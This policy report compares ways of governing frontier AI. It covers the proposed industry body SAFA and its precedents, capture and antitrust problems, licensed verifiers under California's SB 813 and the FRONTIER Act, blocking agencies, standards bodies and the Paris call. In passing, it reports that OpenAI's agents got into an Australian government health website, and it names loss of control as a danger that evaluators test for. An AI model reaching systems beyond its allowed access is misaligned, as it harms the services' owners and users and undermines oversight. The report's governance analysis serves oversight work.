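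King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulatory programme, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the emissions that plants had to report to the federal government, weighted by toxicity. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. The whole industry was getting cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members. The programme had apparently attracted companies that wanted its reputation without doing the work, and it had no way to make them do it.

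Joining was not random, so a company's size or range of products might explain part of the difference. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) later tried to allow for this and reached a similar conclusion. Plants whose owners took part had about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not.

Yet the same two economists found that taking part cut the number of accidents by around two-thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, a voluntary code can spread good practice that companies have their own reasons to want, but it does much less where following it would mainly benefit someone else.

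The association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The early results are therefore evidence against self-regulation without sanctions, but don't show how well the stricter programme works.

### What separates the three

| | Can a company stay out? | Who inspects | What happens to a bad performer | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Hardly, by law | FINRA's examiners | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties |
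| INPO | Hardly, because of insurance | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Exposure to peers and higher premiums | The NRC can shut the plant |
| Responsible Care, first decade | Yes | The company itself | Nothing in practice | The government regulated plants but had no role in the programme |
| SAFA, as reported | Undecided | Accredited auditors, perhaps SAFA too | Not set out | None |
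| Joint Commitment | Yes | An auditor the company picks | Perhaps action by the Federal Trade Commission | No agency designated |

Three features of FINRA and INPO that early Responsible Care lacked may explain the difference. A company could not easily stay outside, someone else inspected it, and a bad result had consequences for it. Both also had a public regulator that could step in when the private body failed. A shared reputation doesn't explain the difference, since chemical companies had one after Bhopal just as utilities did after Three Mile Island. Neither does independence from the industry, because INPO belonged to the utilities. Three cases can't prove that each of these conditions is necessary, but the experiment with auditors in Gujarat also suggests that they matter.

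The conditions also depend on each other. A company can ignore an inspection's findings if there are no consequences, as Peach Bottom's owner did for years. But when membership is voluntary, consequences give the worst companies a reason to leave. If SAFA fined a developer for releasing a model too early, the developer could resign and release the next one without any review.

SAFA would start with some disadvantages that the precedents did not have. FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 firms with little loss of income, but a body funded equally by three companies would lose a third of its income if it drove one out. American utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so a plant manager could show another utility's engineers his control room without losing customers to them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and evaluators who visit all three would learn valuable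 secrets.

There is also less agreement on what to inspect in AI than in nuclear power. INPO's teams could recognise a well-run control room because the industry had operated reactors for decades. Nobody has comparable experience with AI agents, and SAFA would have to write its criteria while the technology was still changing.

AI developers do, however, share some of the utilities' motive. The Hugging Face attack brought an investigation of the whole industry, including companies that had nothing to do with it. The chemical industry's record on accidents suggests that even a SAFA with weak powers could probably improve how companies contain their agents and protect their model weights, because failures there hurt the companies too. It would be less likely to make them delay a profitable model whose main danger is that strangers will use it to make a weapon.

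A public regulator could supply much of what is missing. If the government refused to buy models that had not passed SAFA's review, or a statute required the review, companies would have a strong reason to join. An independent majority on the board would also help, as long as the companies did not choose and replace the independent members. Hassabis's July proposal would have had most of these features once the review became compulsory. SAFA as reported in September had lost the most important one, so comparing it to FINRA now makes it look stronger than it is.

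### Too lenient for members

Critics bring two charges of capture against a body like SAFA, that its rules would be too weak and that they would be too strict. Both can be true of the same rule, because a requirement that three large companies already meet costs them nothing but may be expensive for a newcomer.

The worry that SAFA would be lenient comes from who would fund it and who would write its standards. If SAFA specifies how companies must carry out their voluntary commitments, it could turn a loose promise into an equally loose standard, then accredit auditors to certify that companies meet it. According to 李, one person who had worked with the FMF doubted that such a body would solve much and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation.

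Defenders can reply that the alternative in the United States, for now, is almost no federal rules. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation. A common incident report and a minimum time for outside testing would improve on twelve separate frameworks, even if the companies chose the terms. In Carpenter and Moss's language, this would be weak capture at most, because the public would get less than it should but still more than it has now.

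The reply is good unless SAFA displaces something stronger. Legislators who believe that the industry is handling the problem may feel less need to act, and a company could cite its SAFA certificate in court as proof of reasonable care. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both asked for legislation, which makes deliberate displacement less likely, but it could still happen unintentionally.

Once SAFA has rules, an outsider could test the charge of leniency. The clearest sign of it would be a first set of standards that required none of the founders to change anything. If a founder failed the standards, the finding was published and a release was delayed, that would be good evidence against the charge.

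### Too costly for rivals

Officials in Washington have mostly worried that AI rules would protect large companies from competition. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had warned before he took the job that hasty regulation of AI would entrench the largest technology companies. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the leading American labs a "cartel" in September 2026. He did not object to guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect.

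Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small developers than on large ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that tests, audits and secure facilities cost each developer $20 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $40 billion, but 20% for one that brings in $100 million, and the smaller company may give up or sell itself to the larger one. A 30-day review has a similar effect, because a start-up may not be able to afford a month without its only product.

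Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, may also be unable to meet some standards however much they spend. For example, a standard might require a company to be able to withdraw a dangerous model or watch for misuse after release. Anthropic can do both because its models run on computers it controls, but a developer that publishes its model's weights can do neither. The standard might be justified if open release of a very capable biology model is more dangerous, but it would also remove a competitor that gives its product away.

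Companies have used standards to keep out competitors before. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit feared competition from plastic pipe, which a private fire-safety association was about to approve in its model electrical code. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) that the companies could face antitrust liability for this, although they had broken none of the association's rules.

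SAFA's planners have a partial answer. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would not be in the first round of reviews, and would come under the standards only if their models became capable enough. Such a threshold would spare most start-ups, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford $20 million to have it checked.

But SAFA would also set the benchmarks that decide which models need a review, and companies outside it might have no say in them. The Cato Institute, which likes the accord, similarly complains that smaller firms had no say when others settled the practices that may one day bind them. Leaving out powerful rivals also causes trouble. If a Meta model just below the threshold could do most of what a reviewed model can, the founders would soon complain that their caution was losing them customers, and their competitor clauses would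 let some of them relax their precautions.

Critics who allege regulatory capture have to show more than that incumbents would benefit. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have asked for rules and would gain from ones that burden their rivals. Their requests would make sense if they were plotting against start-ups, but also if they sincerely feared what their models can do. Some opponents of rules also have interests at stake. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who builds large models and would lose sales if they slowed down, while Meta competes with all three founders. The better test is whether a particular rule lowers risk enough to justify the burden on small developers, whatever the proposer's motive.

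### The antitrust problem

Rival companies that agree on safety rules also risk breaking American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreeing on how to test models for dangerous biology knowledge is probably legal, because courts usually weigh the benefits of a common standard against its harm to competition. Agreeing to release models more slowly is riskier, because it looks far more like a cartel's agreement to limit supply.

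According to the Center for AI Safety, a plaintiff has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google on this theory, alleging that they agreed to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. Amodei had acknowledged the problem and wanted the government to issue a narrow waiver for safety discussions. The newsletter suggests that the accord's clause on regular meetings might serve as that waiver.

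The companies would be unwise to rely on that, because a president's signature may make federal prosecutors less likely to object but does not change the statute, and private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue. Brokers are better protected. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising them. Supervision does not guarantee good rules, since those commissions had overcharged investors for decades. But it made the SEC answerable for the commissions and able to end them, which it did that year.

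The companies therefore need protection for their safety meetings that only the government can give. Congress could grant it on condition that SAFA admits smaller developers, publishes its drafts and submits its rules to a public agency for approval. This approval would also partly answer each charge of capture, because officials could reject a rule that was too weak to reduce risk or that mainly kept competitors out.

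## What are the alternatives for independent standard-setting?

A public agency that approved SAFA's rules could reject a bad one, but the three companies would still write the first draft. Four other designs would have someone else write the standards or decide which ones are good enough: government-licensed private verifiers, a public agency that can block models, formal standards bodies that limit industry's share of the votes, and an international agreement. Governments have so far built only parts of these for frontier AI, and companies could gain influence over any of them.

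### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory behind the first design in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government sets an outcome, such as an upper limit on some kind of harm, and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Each company must buy regulation from one of them. The private regulators compete to find better or cheaper methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcome.

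Recent American bills call such bodies independent verification organisations. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to write perfect rules and then freeze them. A verifier can replace an outdated test without waiting for a legislature to act.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws of this kind on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate and remove verifiers. Each applicant can propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency then judges whether the applicant is competent and independent, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

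SB 813 has almost no binding force on developers. The office of Sen. McNerney, the law's author, calls it a voluntary framework. No company has to hire a verifier, and ignoring a verifier's standard doesn't by itself make a company liable. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A developer would therefore volunteer mainly to look careful to customers and courts. The developer may also pay the verifier, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

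An earlier draft of the law, which the California Assembly analysed, would have given the state more control over the content of the standards by creating a commission to write both minimum standards and more demanding "advanced" ones. The final law has no commission and instead requires the agency to convene working groups to help identify standards. These groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The agency may consult consumer groups and unions, but the law doesn't guarantee them a place in the working groups.

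### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has a stricter version before it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the leading sponsors of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its duties increase with the size of the developer:

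| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Reports on new models and on safety incidents |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A published safety framework and a yearly audit of compliance with it |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | A licensed verifier that judges whether the framework is good enough |

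The last duty goes beyond any of the state laws. Even if company B from the earlier example had followed its own framework, the verifier could find its "appropriate" safeguards inadequate.

A company would also find it hard to suppress a bad report. The verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether it considers the response adequate. The public gets a redacted copy, and the Under Secretary can review redactions that seem too broad.

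It is less clear what happens if a company rejects the verifier's advice. The bill allows fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing a verifier access or failing to answer its report, but it doesn't list rejecting the advice as a violation. The Under Secretary could write rules that make corrective action compulsory in some circumstances. Otherwise, the government can stop a model only in an emergency. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model for 45 days provisionally, or for 90 days at a time after a full finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. If a verifier finds a company's safeguards inadequate but sees no imminent catastrophe, the company can probably carry on.

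The bill's definition of acceptable risk is also looser than it sounds, because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $200 billion a year and puts the chance that it will help cause a pandemic with a million deaths at 1% a year. At $13 million per life, roughly the figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the expected loss is 1% of $13 trillion, or $130 billion a year, so the model could pass. A more useful model could be more dangerous and still pass. The verifier would also need an estimate of the benefits, and the developer is the obvious source. Officials could set stricter minimum requirements, but the bill doesn't require them to cap risk.

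### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Developers would choose their own verifiers under both SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act, so a strict verifier might lose business to a lenient one. Drivers in New York State similarly choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. A verifier of frontier models would have only a handful of possible clients, so losing one would hurt it far more than losing a driver hurts a garage.

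The FRONTIER Act contains several defences. Applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary can order a second assessment to check the first, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. A verifier loses its licence if a model it verified is found to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

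That last defence works slowly if officials wait for disasters. Suppose a lenient verifier has five clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that none of them causes one in five years is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. If its licence came up for review after five years, the verifier would probably have a clean record, and so would a strict one. To tell them apart, officials would have to judge the quality of their tests. That takes technical expertise, which the design was supposed to make less necessary in government.

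The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would become verifiers, because one missed danger could bankrupt them, but this much protection removes a strong reason for verifiers to be careful.

Preventing companies from choosing their own evaluators would help. Anthropic (2026) warns of "evaluator shopping" in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for legislators, and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, especially in high-stakes cases. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the non-profit that inspects the auditors of American public companies. The proposed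 body would need government approval for its standards but could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The FRONTIER Act gives much of that role to the Commerce Department but lets developers choose their verifiers.

Lenient verifiers would do more damage if the states could not step in. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), written in response to Amodei's call for federal transparency rules, warned that industry might write a weak federal standard that blocked stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, and Trahan's office says the clause targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The bill is stricter than those laws in most respects, so the exchange may be worthwhile, but only if the Commerce Department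 licenses good verifiers.

### A public agency that can block models

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before airlines can put it into service. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for the most powerful AI models. Qualified third parties would test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. OpenAI published a rival plan eight days before Amodei's essay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan has no power to block a release.

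Anthropic's framework supplies the details. Among its options is an agency that could act if:

- a developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

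The agency could fine the developer, block further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already on the market.

Anthropic also lists ways to stop such an agency from abusing its power. One would weaken the agency considerably by barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If government scientists concluded that a model could help novices make a pathogen, but the developer and its evaluator both called the risk low, the agency would have to allow the release unless it could fault the evaluator's qualifications, time or access. Legislators might still choose this limit, because an administration with wider discretion could block a model to punish a company it disliked.

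Amodei went further in his essay of 30 November, which proposes five principles for legislation, including risk assessments for models used only inside a company and a legal requirement to accept embedded evaluators. The biggest change is to the burden of proof. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, his proposal would let regulators, without having to identify an imminent danger, stop the training or release of a model above certain capability thresholds if the developer lacked adequate safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to show the danger first.

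The essay also suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer could use a much more capable model to help build its successor. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day trial version for itself. The gap is consistent with Amodei's argument that only a law can get every developer to slow down, and it suggests how much less Anthropic is prepared to do alone.

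thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei presents the five principles as a minimum and opposes broad limits on state laws. Some legislators want much more. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

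### Australia's plan

Australia announced its own regulator on 10 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six duties for any frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. The company would have to secure its models throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish a safety framework and follow standards that are updated as the technology changes.

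The new regulator would enforce these duties, while the existing Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. That division might let the regulator start work without first hiring a large scientific staff. The government promised "significant penalties", but Piper Alderman mentions no power to block a model. The government has also not settled which companies the duties cover, when they begin or what independent evaluation involves.

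The Australian Parliament's committee on AI had recommended wider protections for companies that volunteer information about unauthorised activity, so that officials could use that information against them only in limited circumstances. The announcement includes nothing about these protections. They would probably lead to more reports, but a company might also report a serious breach early to limit what officials could do about it.

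Australia is a small market for companies such as OpenAI, which could more easily delay a model's release there than change the model. The European Commission can already restrict or withdraw a model, and it has more leverage because its rules cover far more customers.

### Expertise and the revolving door

Portfolio reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, thinks governments still lack a regulator with enough technical skill. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also lacked the capacity to do all its certification work itself, which is partly why it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of it. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House committee found that the FAA had supervised Boeing inadequately and that Boeing employees acting for the agency had failed to pass on important information. An AI regulator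 without enough experts might likewise have the legal power to block a model but rely on the developer to tell it when to do so.

Governments can hire such experts. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they may leave if a developer offers higher pay. Paul Christiano, the government adviser on the OpenAI Foundation's board, used to work at OpenAI. An official who hopes for a job at a developer may be reluctant to block its model.

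Research on other agencies gives mixed results. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, mostly found the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Lawyers who left to join law firms that defended clients against the commission had pursued tougher cases, perhaps because this showed their skill. Both effects could occur in AI. An evaluator impresses future employers by finding a subtle flaw, but a manager who delays a launch by three months may not impress them.

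People who change jobs can also take secrets with them. The accounting firm KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG employees improved some of the files before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams. An AI company that knew an agency's secret test questions could similarly prepare a model for them.

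Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for auditors, and an agency could adopt them too. But a two-year ban on working for any developer might deter the people the agency needs. A shorter ban, with full pay while it lasts, combined with a permanent rule against handling a former employer's models, would probably deter fewer recruits.

### Who would the agency's rules protect?

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own dominance. David Sacks, who had already accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, repeated the charge after the November essay. He claimed that a model bill circulated by Anthropic's lobbyists would apply to models trained with a hundredth of the computing power used for today's leading models. He argued that a start-up that adapted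 a large open model could face the full burden of audits and embedded inspectors.

The framework that Anthropic published in June would exempt most start-ups. Its computing threshold is low, at 10²⁵ operations, but it covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Sacks was describing a later draft, which may have dropped or changed this financial test. Legislators can check the draft's wording to see whether his charge holds. If the test is missing, restoring it would address most of his objection without weakening the rules for Anthropic.

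### Standards bodies with enforced balance

Formal standards bodies already have rules on open participation, public comment and voting, but companies still had by far the largest presence on JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards. A stronger system would enforce a limit on each interest group's share of the votes and pay for people who can't afford to attend. *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), Christine Galvagna's paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommended that the EU widen its funding for civil-society groups and support a central hub to help them take part.

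Civil society groups need funding to take part in standard-setting because the work is slow and unpaid. A company can assign an engineer to a committee for three years as part of her job, while a consumer group may have to choose between the committee and its other campaigns. A budget of $3 million a year, the size of the FMF's, would pay for 20 full-time experts at $150,000 each. Corporate Europe Observatory found only 13 people from civil society on JTC 21, and many of them presumably had other duties.

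Who funds experts affects whose side they can afford to take. AI standards bodies could copy a scheme run by California's utilities regulator, which lets groups claim their costs if they make a substantial contribution to one of its decisions. The utilities pay these costs and ultimately pass them on to customers. Because the regulator decides the claims, a group can oppose a utility and still be paid by it. A similar levy on AI developers would have the same advantage over voluntary grants from them.

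Many experts have ties to the industry, which makes balance harder to enforce. Suppose a committee has 30 votes and allows developers ten. If consultants with undisclosed AI clients hold another six, the developers' side could have 16 votes, a majority. Non-profits have ties too. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety work, was an early investor in Anthropic. Members would have to declare their clients, grants and shareholdings, and the committee would have to bar anyone with strong ties to a developer from holding a vote reserved for other interests.

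Standards bodies give outsiders their best chance to shape the text of a standard, but they do little to enforce it after publication. They rarely test companies themselves. Instead, a company declares that it conforms or pays a certifier, and it faces no consequence for failing to conform unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires the standard. Because the process is slow, it suits subjects that change little, such as how an auditor declares conflicts of interest, what an incident report contains or who inside a company must approve a release.

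### An international agreement

A developer can train a model in one country and sell it in most others, so national rules may duplicate or contradict each other. In November 2026 Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands joined ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. The signatories also agreed to develop common technical standards and follow them.

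The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Still, the Paris call is broader than SAFA or the White House accord in that several governments and companies outside the United States would help write the standards.

Common standards require common definitions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a legal comparison by the Washington research centre CSIS, finds that countries and American states disagree on key definitions and on which models to cover. Even two American proposals from the summer of 2026 differ on what counts as a critical safety incident. The FRONTIER Act would include any loss of control of a model, while Anthropic's framework includes it only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify only under the FRONTIER Act's definition.

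Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed a shared way to measure capability, with developers required to show that they have suitable safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. One of the measures would be perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the three correct next words in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities and so has a lower perplexity.

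Perplexity is attractive for an international rule because it takes little compute to measure and doesn't depend on a company's opinion of its own model. But two models with the same score can differ greatly in what they can do with tools or how readily they disobey instructions. Every company would also have to test on the same text, and no model could have been trained on it. Portfolio reports that Suleyman, whose company published perplexity results on the same day as OpenAI, told Axios the measure was not enough by itself. The companies that propose the measure would also have a conflict of interest if they helped set the thresholds.

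Governments might bring industry influence into the talks. In November 2023, while Mistral was lobbying against strict European rules, France joined Germany and Italy in arguing that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. A government that sees a developer as a national champion may defend the developer's interests without being pressured to. If a common standard needs every signatory's consent, one such government can weaken it for everyone.

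*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade restrictions to enforce an international agreement. An international body would certify countries rather than companies, by checking whether each country enforced minimum rules on its own developers. Participating countries would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries. That would be a powerful incentive if the largest markets took part. If the United States or China stayed out, members could lose access to some of the best models while having little effect on how anyone built them.

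### How the four compare

| | Who writes the standard? | Who can change it? | Who checks? | Who imposes a consequence? | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | Verifiers write the tests; the Commerce Department sets minimum requirements | Verifiers, within their approved plans; the department | A verifier the developer chooses | Courts can impose fines; the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model in an emergency | Verifiers compete to be lenient |
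| Blocking agency (Amodei) | Legislators and the agency | Legislators and the agency | The agency or evaluators it authorises | The agency, perhaps through a court | Officials depend on developers for knowledge and future jobs |
| Balanced standards body | A committee that limits each interest's votes | The same committee | The developer or a certifier | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires the standard | Developers can pay for more experts and hide their ties to others |
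| International agreement (Paris call) | Governments and companies, in work still to come | The signatories | Independent testers, to an extent the companies have yet to define | Nobody so far | Governments protect their own developers |

A blocking agency is the only one of the four options that could routinely stop a dangerous model before release. It would need protection from both politicians and companies, since one decision could cost a developer billions. Licensed verifiers could probably start sooner, because some organisations already do similar work, but they would need competent officials to supervise them. The standards body and the Paris call could improve the rules a regulator applies, but they can't replace a regulator.

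### Public limits, private methods

The designs can be combined, and the FRONTIER Act divides the work between government and private verifiers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, approves of keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. Lawmakers can still decide how much risk the public has to accept while leaving the choice of tests to experts.

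For biological weapons, a public agency might hold a consultation and then set a limit on how much a model may help novices, such as a ten-percentage-point improvement in their results in a trial. A model that exceeded this limit would need safeguards that stopped at least 99% of attempts to get past them. Licensed verifiers would design the trials and the attacks. The agency would assign a verifier to each developer, repeat a sample of the tests and block any model that failed. Once several verifiers agreed on a method, a standards body could write it into a standard, and other countries could accept the results without repeating the tests.

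Companies A and B from the earlier example, whose models helped novices by 15 points and let 3% of attacks through, would both fail, and neither could change that result by rewriting its own framework. The developers' engineers could still argue that the trial was badly designed, which is the kind of question where their knowledge is most useful.

The agency would have to set its limits before anyone knew exactly how a ten-point gain in a trial affects the chance of a real attack. It could make them too strict or too loose, and companies would lobby hard over them. But companies would have to make their case in a public consultation, about a number that other people could understand and contest.

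Dividing the work could also leave nobody clearly responsible after a disaster. The verifier could say that officials had approved its methods, the officials could say that the verifier had passed the model, and the developer could point to its certificate. Anthropic's framework sensibly proposes that complying with federal rules should not protect the developer from liability under state law. SB 813 takes a similar approach to audits.
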